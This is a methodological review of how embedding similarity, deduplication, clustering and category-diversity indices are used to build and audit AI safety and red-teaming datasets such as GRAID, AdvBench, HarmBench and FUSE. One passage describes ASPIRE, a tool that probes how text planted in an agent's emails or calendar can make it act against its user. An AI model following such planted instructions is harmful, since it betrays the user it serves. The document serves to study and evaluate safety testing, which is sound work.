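A threshold filter goes through the candidates in turn and keeps a prompt only if it is farther than a distance t from every prompt kept so far. The developer sets t, and the data then determine how many prompts remain.

The order in which a filter processes examples can change which ones it keeps. Suppose P and Q are 0.15 apart, Q and R are 0.15 apart, and P and R are 0.28 apart. With a minimum distance of t = 0.2, a filter that starts with P keeps P and R, while one that starts with Q keeps only Q. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), an image dataset for guardrail models, avoids this dependence on order by linking every pair of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 and keeping the best image from each connected group. But a chain of links can put two images in the same group even if they are farther apart than the limit, like P and R in the example.

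Similarity thresholds can remove most of a collection. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and kept 40,961 after removing near-duplicates with two measures of word overlap and one of embedding similarity. They then narrowed the set to 1,000 examples without using distance. They first filtered by GPT-4o's scores for the quality of a model's answers, which left 2,368 examples, and then repeatedly removed examples from overrepresented combinations of source and harm category.

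Filtering by embedding similarity may reduce coverage more than a simpler filter would. *Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?* (2026) compares embedding similarity with SimHash, which gives similar short codes to texts with similar wording.

| | SimHash | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts removed | 6.8% | 14.7% |
| Near-duplicates remaining | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Subject areas retained | 95.4% | 88.2% |
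| Rare subject areas lost | 3.9% | 11.6% |

The embedding filter removed more than twice as many prompts but still left more near-duplicates. It may have lost more rare subjects partly because its threshold was strict, since any filter that removes more prompts is likely to lose more of them.

### Comparisons with random and category-balanced sets

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) come close to isolating the effect of position. They added small numbers of safety examples to 20,000 ordinary training examples, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, and scored the harmfulness of its replies from 0 to 4. One method chose safety examples at random within each harm category, another chose those closest to the category's average embedding, and a third chose those most similar to labelled examples from another dataset. All three took equal numbers from each category.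 Without safety examples, the score was 2.37.

| Examples added | Random | Random within categories | Closest to category average | Closest to outside examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 1.91 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1.29 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

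The second and third columns of scores differ only in how the examples were picked within each category. Central examples did better at sizes up to 150 and worse from 250 onwards, perhaps because they resemble one another and adding more of them helps little. Both embedding methods choose typical examples, so their successes are not evidence for choosing distant prompts, as farthest-point selection does. Pham and colleagues ran each embedding method only once per size, while the random methods' scores are averages with margins of up to 0.20.

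Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, compared ways of choosing 1,200 safety examples from one dataset. One method grouped the embeddings into clusters and chose representative examples. Their own method uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal state into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. They kept the features that were active more often in safety prompts than in ordinary ones, then chose prompts that covered as many of these as possible. These are the averages of their results on six safety tests:

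| Selection method | Average share of unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.1% |
| Embedding clusters | 12.2% |
| Most new safety features per prompt | 10.9% |
| Most new safety features per word | 8.9% |
| Deliberately few safety features | 13.2% |

Selecting data by clustering the embeddings worked only slightly better than selecting it at random. Li and colleagues suggest that topic and vocabulary influence the clusters, whereas their features concentrate on safety. Counting features per prompt favoured long prompts, and the resulting model did worse on plainly worded harmful requests than the model trained on randomly selected data. Dividing the count by the number of words corrected this. But the set chosen for low coverage did about as well as the random set, which is hard to explain if coverage of these features is what matters.

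A study of building-site hazards, not AI safety, compares distance with coverage directly. In *SafeBuild-Bench*, Cui, Cai and colleagues (2026) selected a tenth of 8,200 inspection records using both model uncertainty and embedding diversity, then compared the selection with 100 random sets of the same size. The selected records were farther apart than the random ones (average cosine similarity between nearest neighbours was 0.825, against 0.887), but they covered 305 safety regulations, while the random sets covered 304 on average. Selecting by uncertainty alone covered only 80, so adding diversity raised coverage to about the random level but not beyond it.

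### How GRAID generates prompts

*GRAID*, from a team at the bank Capital One, generates guardrail training data in two stages. The team starts with 600 examples for each of four classes: illegal activities, violent or harmful behaviour, insulting or toxic language, and controversial topics. They sampled these examples evenly across text lengths and used a similarity threshold to avoid near-duplicates.

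The first stage, which the team calls geometric, gives each prompt x a target vector. This is the sum of the vectors that the generator, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, assigns to the prompt's tokens before processing them:

t = e(x₁) + … + e(xₙ)

The generator receives the target vector followed by an instruction that names the class. The team fine-tunes it to reproduce prompts from these inputs with the loss

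loss = cross-entropy + α Σ wᵢ ‖t − eᵢ‖

The cross-entropy term rewards the generator for predicting the right tokens. The second term penalises distance between the target t and the output tokens' vectors eᵢ. Its weights wᵢ are proportional to exp(−‖t − eᵢ‖), so the closest tokens count most. The team tried six values of α and chose α = 3.

To produce new data, the team gives the generator the target vector and class of an existing prompt. The generator can't recover the exact text, so it writes a variation. The targets at this stage are the positions of prompts the team already has, although the team describes them as spread across the embedding space. This stage therefore adds prompts around known examples, not specifically in the gaps between them.

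A sum of token vectors is also a crude description of a prompt. It ignores word order, so "Help Anna read Ben's diary" and "Help Ben read Anna's diary" have the same target, even though the victim is different. The sum can also be larger for longer prompts. If all token vectors had length 1 and were perpendicular, the target for n different tokens would have length √n. It would lie √(n − 1) from each of the prompt's own tokens and √(n + 1) from any other token. For a prompt of 15 different tokens, these distances are 3.74 and 4.00, so the loss would give one of the prompt's own tokens only about 1.3 times the weight of an unrelated one.

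Real token vectors are not perpendicular, but the team did find that the generator tended to write very short texts when the target was compared with the average of the output tokens instead. The team also warns that distances may become less meaningful in very high-dimensional spaces. In the 15-token example, the right and wrong tokens are almost equally far from the target, which shows how this could affect the loss. This is less of a concern in the second stage, which compares each prompt with a close variation of itself.

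In this second stage, another language model, Mixtral, rewrites the prompts, for example by changing their tone or length or by adding irrelevant details. Each rewrite must pass three checks:

- Its cosine similarity to the original must not exceed 0.85 under the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2.
- Mixtral must judge that the original class label still applies.
- Mixtral must confirm that the rewrite makes at least one of the requested kinds of change.

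If a rewrite fails, Mixtral generates another using feedback, for up to five rounds of checks. The similarity limit applies only between a rewrite and its original, so two rewrites can still be nearly identical.

In the household example, rewording B is exactly the minimum distance from A and would pass. The diary question C would fail both because it is too close to A and because it breaks a different rule. The second stage therefore favours new wording for the same class of harm, which is useful for training but narrower than finding new harms.

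### Results and missing controls

The team trained two classifiers, ModernBERT and RoBERTa, on each version of the data. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the four classes.

| Test set and classifier | Starting data | After the geometric stage | After both stages | Both stages, unchecked rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, ModernBERT | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
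| BeaverTails, RoBERTa | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard, ModernBERT | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| WildGuard, RoBERTa | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Training examples per class | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

On WildGuard, the geometric stage lowered ModernBERT's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.75 even though F1 rose. This can happen because F1 here weights every class equally, while accuracy weights every test prompt equally. But the published figures for the starting data are inconsistent. The four class scores average 0.63, not the published 0.68, and none is above 0.76, which makes an accuracy of 0.78 impossible if every prompt belongs to one of the four classes. The size of the F1 gain and the drop in accuracy are therefore both uncertain. The BeaverTails figures don't have this problem.

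Even a reliable gain would not show that geometry caused it. The geometric stage doubles the training data, and 600 examples per class is few enough that almost any sensible addition might help. The study has no control of equal size made without the target vectors. Several would be possible:

| 600 extra prompts per class | Question the comparison would answer |
|---|---|
| Real prompts from the same source | Are the generated prompts as useful as real ones? |
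| Paraphrases by an ordinary language model | Does GRAID do better than simple rewording? |
| Output of the same generator, given only the class name | Does the target vector help? |
| Output of a generator trained with α = 0 | Does the distance term in the loss help? |

The last control tests geometry most specifically, because its generator would still receive the target vector and lack only the distance penalty.

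The second stage has a control of equal size, a random sample of Mixtral's rewrites taken before any checks. Training on this sample gave an F1 0.01 to 0.05 lower than training on checked rewrites. This supports checking synthetic data, but the control skips both the similarity limit and the label check. Wrong labels harm a classifier however far apart the texts are, so the label check alone might account for the whole difference. Separating the two effects would take four training sets of the same size: one with both checks, one with only the similarity limit, one with only the label check, and one with neither.

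The sets should also match in length. On BeaverTails, sentences averaged 25.9 words in the rewrites that passed, up from 14.5 in their originals, and 17.9 words in those that failed, up from 13.9. Longer additions may make it easier to get below the similarity limit, and the classifier may then do better because the prompts are longer. The team's significance tests resample the test prompts, which shows how much the scores depend on that sample but not which part of the method caused the gain or how much scores vary between training runs.

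### Why a better classifier is not evidence of new harms

A higher F1 score shows that the added data helped the classifier sort the test prompts, but rewordings alone can do that. If a household guardrail misses unusual ways of asking where a present is hidden, 600 more versions of that question may improve its score without covering any new type of harm. Conversely, if a generated prompt covers a harm that doesn't occur in the test set, the score can't measure that added coverage.

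The four classes are also too broad to reveal a new kind of harm. BeaverTails has 14 categories, and *GRAID* merges several of these, including financial crime, privacy violations and misinformation, into "illegal activities". A rewrite that turned a question about theft into one about private data would keep its label, so the results would not show the change.

A better test would use the original categories. A developer could remove every privacy prompt from the starting data, run the pipeline, and have people count how many of the new prompts concern privacy. The developer could then check whether a classifier trained on the new prompts catches more of the test set's privacy prompts than one trained on an equal number of ordinary paraphrases.

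## Duplicate counts and cluster maps of existing safety benchmarks

Researchers also use embedding distance to audit published safety benchmarks, by counting repeated prompts or by mapping the kinds of harm the prompts cover. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) counts near-duplicates in AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and in the 200 standard requests of HarmBench.

### From a threshold to a duplicate count

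Golchin and Wetter embedded the prompts with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and computed the cosine similarity of every pair within each benchmark. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold, and as unique otherwise. For comparison, they drew random samples of the same sizes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Prompts with a match at 0.85 | Mathematics problems with a match at 0.85 |
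|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | about 89% | about 6% |
| HarmBench | 16% | 3.5% |

More than 45% of the AdvBench prompts still had a match at 0.95, and more than 11% had one at 0.99.

These shares are larger than what a builder could delete, because one prompt from each group has to stay. At 0.95, at least 234 AdvBench prompts have a match. Removing the repeats among 234 prompts would delete 117 if they form pairs and 233 if they form a single group.

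At a similarity threshold of 0.90, which Golchin and Wetter chose for their later experiments, keeping one prompt per group left 207 of the 520 AdvBench prompts and all 200 HarmBench prompts. AdvBench looks repetitive at every threshold reported, but the HarmBench result depends on the threshold, since 32 of its prompts count as duplicated at 0.85 and none do at 0.90.

The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which measures overlap between texts on a scale from 0 to 1, removes repeats within training data at 0.95. To catch more test questions that have leaked into training, it lowers the threshold to 0.80 when one of the texts comes from an evaluation. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) uses a cosine threshold of 0.75 for mathematical statements, chosen after a trial that weighed wrongly merged problems against missed duplicates. Tacheny's results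 imply that this threshold is specific to the encoder used.

### How chains merge unlike prompts

In Golchin and Wetter's description, one match is enough for a prompt to join a group, so chains of matches can merge unlike prompts, just as they can merge unlike images in *SafeAtlas-VL*. If every link in a chain has a cosine of at least t, the similarity between the two ends of a chain with m links can be as low as

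cos(m × arccos t)

as long as the total angle stays below 180 degrees.

| Links in the chain | Lowest similarity at t = 0.85 | At t = 0.90 | At t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 3 | −0.09 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

These are worst cases, in which every link turns in the same direction. But even a short chain can merge different harms. In the household example, the question about the hidden present has a similarity of 0.85 to its rewording and 0.88 to the question about the hidden diary. Even if the rewording and the diary question have a similarity of only 0.74, a threshold of 0.85 puts all three in one group, because both are linked to the question about the present. If the builder keeps only one prompt from the group, one of the two rules goes untested.

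A stricter method puts prompts in the same group only if every pair reaches the threshold. This prevents chains, but the present and diary questions would still form a group. A builder can compute a count such as 207 both ways and read the groups that differ to see how much chaining affects it.

### Shared phrasing or shared intent

Golchin and Wetter say that prompts with cosine similarity above 0.90 have similar sentence structures and identical malicious intent, and they give example groups. They also acknowledge that many prompts in safety datasets begin with the same words. A high similarity could therefore come from the shared opening, the shared intent or both.

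A rough calculation shows how much a shared opening can raise the similarity between two prompts. Suppose the first halves of the prompts are identical, and an encoder averages the vectors of each prompt's two halves. If each second half has a similarity of 0.2 to the opening and to the other second half, the two prompts score 0.67, below all the thresholds. The table gives the similarity that the second halves need for the prompts to match.

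| Threshold for the whole prompts | Similarity needed between the second halves |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 |

By this estimate, shared openings could considerably inflate the duplicate count at 0.85 but explain much less of it at 0.95. Even at 0.95, similarly worded items may have different aims.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, used the same encoder and found a similarity of only 0.19 among the prompts within AdvBench and HarmBench. The very high scores must therefore come from smaller groups of similar prompts, not mainly from a component common to the whole benchmark.

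The way AdvBench was made would produce such families of similar requests. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced it, the team wrote 50 harmful requests by hand. They then repeatedly showed a language model five of these, chosen at random, and asked for ten new ones. Imitating the same small pool of examples encourages repeated phrasing and aims. The *HarmBench* (2024) team instead wrote its requests by hand, guided by a summary of four AI companies' usage policies.

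The mathematics sample is a weak control for phrasing. Each GSM8K problem has its own story, names and objects, so two problems that need the same arithmetic can be far apart in embedding space. The nearly 94% uniqueness rate therefore reflects varied stories at least as much as varied mathematics. A closer control would be 520 harmless one-sentence instructions with the same openings as the AdvBench prompts.

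There is some evidence that high MiniLM scores usually go with the same meaning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) used this encoder to look for repeated steps in language models' reasoning and found that pairs scoring above 0.85 had nearly identical meanings. Harmful requests, however, can differ only in whom they would harm, which is uncommon among reasoning steps. *A Geometric Profile of Semantic Information in Text* (2026) found that distinct sentences in book chapters almost never reached 0.90, so the AdvBench matches are unusual compared with ordinary prose.

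Shared phrasing and shared intent probably both contribute, but we can't determine from the audit how much each does. To find out, someone could remove the common openings, recompute the scores, and have people judge a random sample of the matched pairs for whether both items in each pair ask for the same thing.

### Counting repeats by character overlap

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, checked their own test set without an encoder. It contains 200 open-ended harm queries about biology and chemistry. They converted each query to lower case, removed the spaces, and listed every run of eight consecutive characters. For two queries with sets of runs S and T, the overlap is

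Jaccard similarity = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

Character overlap is the number of runs that occur in both queries, divided by the number that occur in either. The present and diary questions share 23 runs out of 50, which gives 0.46. The present question and its rewording share 5 out of 101, or 0.05. Neither pair reaches the 0.80 threshold that Jin and colleagues used for duplicates. Character overlap therefore misses reworded repeats, but it is also less likely to make a short new request in familiar words look like a copy.

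Two queries that share a long passage can have high overlap even if they ask for different things. If both quote the same 500 characters and then ask different 40-character questions, their overlap is about 0.86. Someone still has to read the matches to check that they ask for the same thing.

Jin and colleagues found 38 redundant queries, leaving 162. All 38 came from LAB-Bench ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures and one of the four sources. Its 66 queries formed 28 groups, the largest with 12, 9 and 7 members.

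The number of distinct queries depends little on the overlap threshold. Only 155 of the 19,900 possible pairs reached an overlap of 0.50, and the groups formed at 0.80 already contain 143 pairs. If all 143 reach 0.50, only 12 other pairs do. Each of those could merge at most two groups, so lowering the threshold to 0.50 would leave at least 150 distinct queries.

### From duplicates to an effective sample size

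Jin and colleagues treat the 162 groups as the effective sample size. Confidence intervals that assume 200 independent queries are then too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

That factor is probably too small for the plain average over all 200 queries, because it ignores the unequal group sizes. The design effect introduced earlier, 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), is exact only when all groups are the same size. For groups of sizes m₁, m₂ and so on, in a set of n queries, the average size n̄ has to give large groups more weight:

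n̄ = Σ mᵢ² / n

The squared sizes of the *FUSE* groups, including the single queries, add up to 486, so n̄ is 486/200, or 2.43. The correction then depends on ρ, the correlation within groups.

| Correlation within groups | Effective number of queries | Intervals too narrow by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 0.16 | 163 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 117 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 82 | 1.56 |

The group of 12 causes much of the difference. If all its members behave alike, a single observation determines 6% of the average. The factor of 1.11 applies with perfectly correlated results if the analyst averages within each group and then weights the groups equally.

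Jin and colleagues also computed results with equal weights. The ranking of their 12 models by expected harm hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but some scores did. The share of queries on which Claude Opus 4.5 gave no compliant answer rose from 23.0% (46 of 200) to 28.4% (46 of 162), so none of those 46 queries had a near-copy. The repeated laboratory questions had made the model look more compliant than it was on distinct queries.

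The correction is much larger for *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Results on questions from the same rule had an average correlation of 0.896, which reduced the effective sample size to about 130. For a score of 75%, this increased the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

Textual similarity can suggest the groups, but only a model's results can provide the correlation. Miller's clustered standard error estimates its effect directly:

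SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same group. If related items tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The formula also works for groups of unequal size.

If a model answers every prompt safely, as is common in safety testing, all the deviations are zero and so is the standard error, however the prompts are grouped. A tester then needs an upper bound on the failure rate instead. With 520 independent AdvBench prompts, the rule of thumb 3/n gives a bound of about 0.6%. If each of the 207 groups at 0.90 counts as one observation, the bound is about 1.4%. Kaur considers substituting groups for prompts only a first approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure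 rate vary between groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that in simulations of small benchmarks with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model of the groups produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should.

Repeated replies raise the same problem as repeated prompts. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful replies on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The published count can be used to estimate how many prompts can trigger a harmful reply, but not how many replies are harmful.

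### A map of five safety benchmarks

Duplicate counts compare pairs of prompts, whereas a cluster map groups the prompts of whole benchmarks by topic. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues embedded prompts from Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, AILuminate, WildGuardMix and a dataset by the company Gretel. They reduced the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then divided the map into six clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre.

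To judge how well the clusters separated, they used the silhouette score. For a prompt i, it is

s(i) = [b(i) − a(i)] / max[a(i), b(i)]

where a(i) is the average distance to the other prompts in its own cluster and b(i) is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 if a prompt is much nearer to its own cluster, 0 if both are equally near, and negative if the other cluster is nearer. Bennion and colleagues report an average of 0.470. A prompt with that score is roughly half as far from its own cluster as from the next.

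Data without natural groups can still get a fairly high silhouette score. If points are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in the middle produces two "clusters" with an average silhouette of 0.63. An even spread over a plane scores lower, but k-means will still divide it into compact regions. UMAP can also distort distances, so clusters may look more distinct on the map than they are in the original embeddings.

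Bennion and colleagues also chose the configuration by its silhouette score. They compared up to 16 combinations of two encoders, two distance measures, and two settings each of UMAP and t-SNE, another mapping method. The one they chose had one of the highest scores, and they preferred it to similar ones because it ran fastest.

Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result a little. If 16 configurations were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.024, the uncertainty given for the chosen score, the best would exceed the average by about 0.04. A bigger problem is that picking by score favours the configuration with the sharpest boundaries, whether those boundaries follow harm, writing style or prompt length. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence that the search found sharp boundaries than that the prompts fall into natural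 harm categories.

The evidence for six clusters is also thin. The silhouette score peaked at 0.455 with six clusters, while the elbow method, another common criterion, indicated five. Bennion and colleagues say they chose six partly because an existing taxonomy had led them to expect more clusters. A further run scored 0.472, but repeating the procedure mainly tests whether the map is stable. *PsychoSafe* (2026) clustered prompts from several other safety datasets and aimed from the start for 15 to 20 groups, to match the detail of earlier taxonomies.

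GPT-4 assigned the harm labels based on four prompts from each cluster, 24 in all, from a planned sample of 8,175. It used the Aegis 2.0 categories, with "Other" for anything that didn't fit, but never chose "Other". A cluster could therefore mix several harms, or contain one missing from the taxonomy, and still be assigned an existing category.

A suitable test would run the whole procedure, including the search for the best configuration, on data without harm categories. For example, a researcher could shuffle the values of each embedding dimension among the prompts and see what score the procedure reaches. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compares a silhouette score on a UMAP map with 1,000 random permutations. Shuffling the labels works when they exist before the map, but it would prove little about k-means clusters. K-means fits its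 clusters to the map, so they would beat shuffled labels even if the points were spread evenly.

### Prompt length as a rival explanation

Prompt length also varies greatly across the five benchmarks. The median prompt has between 55 and 136 characters in Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and AILuminate, but more than 700 in the Gretel dataset and WildGuardMix. Length affects cosine similarity, so it may have influenced the map.

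Prompt length matters for the main conclusions about coverage. Bennion and colleagues report that the two benchmarks with long prompts concentrate on different harms, Gretel on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm. Their prompts may cluster separately because they concern different harms, because they contain long scenarios, or both. Bennion and colleagues recognise length as a possible confounder and suggest that long prompts test behaviour in more realistic situations. If so, length is part of what the benchmark designers intended, but it still isn't a type of harm.

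A researcher could first test how well length alone predicts a prompt's cluster. If it predicts well, the researcher could repeat the analysis on prompts of similar length from all five benchmarks, although the sets of short prompts and the sets of long prompts may overlap little in length. People could also label the harm in a random sample from each cluster without seeing the map. If the supposed self-harm cluster contains long stories about many harms, the apparent focus of WildGuardMix is at least partly an effect of format.

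Visual comparisons of spread have a related weakness, because a larger set tends to fill more of a t-SNE map. *SoSBench* (2025) argues from such a map that its 3,000 harmful instructions in six scientific fields are more diverse than the prompts in AdvBench and StrongREJECT, because they cover a broader area. But AdvBench has only 520 prompts and StrongREJECT has 313. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers, such as the 300 prompts in the short version of *SoSBench* and 300 from each of the other sets.

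### Copies are easier to establish than gaps

Evidence beyond MiniLM also supports the conclusion that AdvBench contains many repeats. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) used a subset of 50 requests because the full set contained many duplicates. The exact percentages are less certain because they depend on what counts as a duplicate. On 13,197 real user prompts, *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found 5.8% duplicates when it required exact copies and 31.3% when it allowed small differences in wording. Real users evidently repeat themselves too, so repetition alone doesn't make a test set unrealistic.

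Kaur's comparison of benchmarks with ordinary chatbot queries also gave similar results with two different methods. Prompts within AdvBench and HarmBench were over three times as similar to one another as to the user queries, both with MiniLM and with TF-IDF, which compares weighted word counts. However, harmful requests share subjects and vocabulary that ordinary queries lack, so almost any text measure would find some difference. Kaur notes that the comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks.

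A person can easily check a suspected copy by reading the two prompts and deciding whether they are the same request. Researchers can also plant copies and count how many a method catches. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) added 60 exact and near copies to 7,715 mathematics questions and used a sampling method that let at most one duplicate into each batch. A random sample of 100 would contain fewer than one planted copy on average, so only the larger batches test the method properly.

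A gap in coverage can't be checked by reading a pair of prompts, as a duplicate can. The map of five benchmarks can show that one has few prompts where another has many, but it can't show a harm that is missing from all five. An empty area may also not correspond to any meaningful request. A crowded area doesn't prove that benchmarks are interchangeable, either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that safety benchmarks with the same label, such as refusal or bias, often ranked models differently.

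An auditor needs a list of harms that the set ought to cover and a reliable way to sort prompts into those harms to show that the set has a gap. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) used a GPT-4 classifier to sort ten earlier datasets into 44 categories. Self-harm, crimes involving animals and violations of personal privacy had too few prompts, and after removing duplicates the team had to write new ones for many categories. These gaps depend on the list and the classifier, but anyone who doubts a gap can check it by searching the datasets for prompts about that harm.

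## Judging novelty by harm categories, judge models and target behaviour

A builder can also judge novelty without embeddings. They can label each prompt with a category of harm and count the categories, ask an expert or a judge model whether two prompts seek the same harm, or run the prompts and check whether they expose different failures in the target model. Accurate labels or a careful judge would separate the question about the hidden present from the one about the hidden diary. But labels and judges are also sometimes wrong, and some of their errors resemble those of encoders.

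### Two indices of category diversity

He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, describe a tool that looks for ways in which text planted in an AI agent's emails or calendar could make the agent do something its user never asked for. For each confirmed failure, the tool records the consequence, the method and the place where the text was planted. The team then checks whether the failures are concentrated in a few categories. If p_k is the share of items in category k, and there are K categories, the two indices are

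normalised Shannon entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln K

Gini-Simpson index = 1 − Σ p_k²

Normalised entropy runs from 0, when all items are in one category, to 1, when every category has the same number of items. The Gini-Simpson index is the probability that two items drawn at random belong to different categories, and its maximum is 1 − 1/K for K categories. He et al. report a version for small samples that draws the two items without replacement.

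The table applies the plain formulas to sets of 60 prompts for the household assistant.

| Prompts on surprises, prying and forgery | Rules covered | Normalised entropy | Gini-Simpson index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 and 20 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 30, 1 and 29 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 30, 0 and 30 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 50, 5 and 5 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The set with no prompts about prying scores better than the last set on both indices, although the last set covers all three rules. He et al. say that entropy heavily penalises the omission of rare categories, but replacing the only prompt about prying with another prompt about forgery lowers entropy only from 0.70 to 0.63. A simple count of the rules covered shows the loss more clearly.

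Neither index measures variety within a category. A set with 20 copies of one question for each rule gets the same score as a set with 20 different questions for each. The Vendi Score equals the exponential of the unnormalised entropy if prompts in the same category have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. The first set in the table would then have a Vendi Score of 3, however many different requests it contains.

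These measures also miss any harm that the taxonomy leaves out. Suppose the assistant should also keep secrets, but the taxonomy has no category for that. The first set still gets a perfect entropy score of 1.00. Adding the fourth category lowers the score to ln 3/ln 4, or 0.79, even though the prompts haven't changed. The Gini-Simpson index stays at 0.67, but its maximum rises to 0.75. Neither figure is very informative unless the builder also publishes the list of categories.

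The Gini-Simpson index is easier to read as an effective number of categories, 1/(1 − index). When *ASPIRE* ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the index for consequences was 0.736, equivalent to about 3.8 equally common consequences. With the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it was 0.475, or about 1.9. He and colleagues conclude that the smaller model concentrated on fewer consequences. But they count only confirmed failures, so a low index can also mean the model tried other consequences without success.

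### How builders choose and inherit categories

Most safety benchmarks start from a list of known harms. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* classifies 170 of the 210 benchmarks it covers (81%) as tests of risks that the builders defined in advance. Only two test for risks that nobody had anticipated. Just 38% tie their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard, and 34% list the risks they leave out.

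Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed practitioners who described how lists of harm categories spread. Those who reused AdvBench or BeaverTails generally adopted the datasets' definitions of harm. One adopted a classifier's definition of toxicity. Another considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category of a published taxonomy, but the dataset was built to cover those categories, and this coverage doesn't show whether it includes harms outside the taxonomy.

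Practitioners who built their own test sets also made choices that their labels don't show. One team working on stigma kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. Another practitioner fixed 22 categories before testing, while a third grouped real conversations afterwards and arrived at six categories. Fixed categories make results easier to compare, but grouping afterwards can reveal a harm that nobody expected. None of the 22 practitioners had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming. Only three came from industry, so practice inside large AI companies may differ.

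*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, found that researchers also often took their criteria for attack success from earlier datasets, classifiers or judge instructions, without explicitly stating what counted as harmful.

### Does the same label mean the same harm?

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* tests how far benchmarks with similar categories agree. It uses five benchmarks that all derive their categories from AI providers' usage policies: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. Each has a set of prompts and a scorer, which consists of a judge model, its instructions and a cut-off. The study applied all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer to 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers rated that reply, so differences between scorers cannot come from differences in the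 replies.

Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviation 0.155 versus 0.099). The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, so the evidence is suggestive. Some gaps between scorers were very large, though. For example, the ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated 97% of the replies to its own prompts unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer rated about 12% of the same replies unsafe.

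For each harm category, the study then measured how closely the models' safety rankings correlate across different benchmarks. It compared this with how closely the rankings on that category correlate with those on the other categories of the same benchmark. If a label identifies a distinct harm that the benchmarks measure similarly, the correlation across benchmarks should be higher.

| Harm category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
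|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Four of the ten categories met the criterion, three of them by less than 0.01. Even the result for fraud is weak evidence that the label picks out something distinct, because the 13 models differ so much in how often they refuse. Some, including two modified to stop them refusing, comply with almost anything, and others refuse almost everything, which raises the correlation between any two categories.

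A benchmark's ranking of models on privacy was far more similar to its own rankings on other harms than to another benchmark's ranking on privacy. Differences in scoring may explain part of this. If a model is asked how data breaches expose private information and gives a general explanation, some scorers count the answer as unsafe, while others accept it because it lacks step-by-step detail.

The study matched categories by the names of their labels and treats this analysis as exploratory. It compared rankings of models, not the labels of individual prompts, so it doesn't show that any prompt was mislabelled. Still, it gives a builder good reason not to merge the privacy prompts of two benchmarks and treat them as examples of one harm. If a test of embedding distance uses such labels as ground truth, a disagreement between taxonomies could be mistaken for an encoder error.

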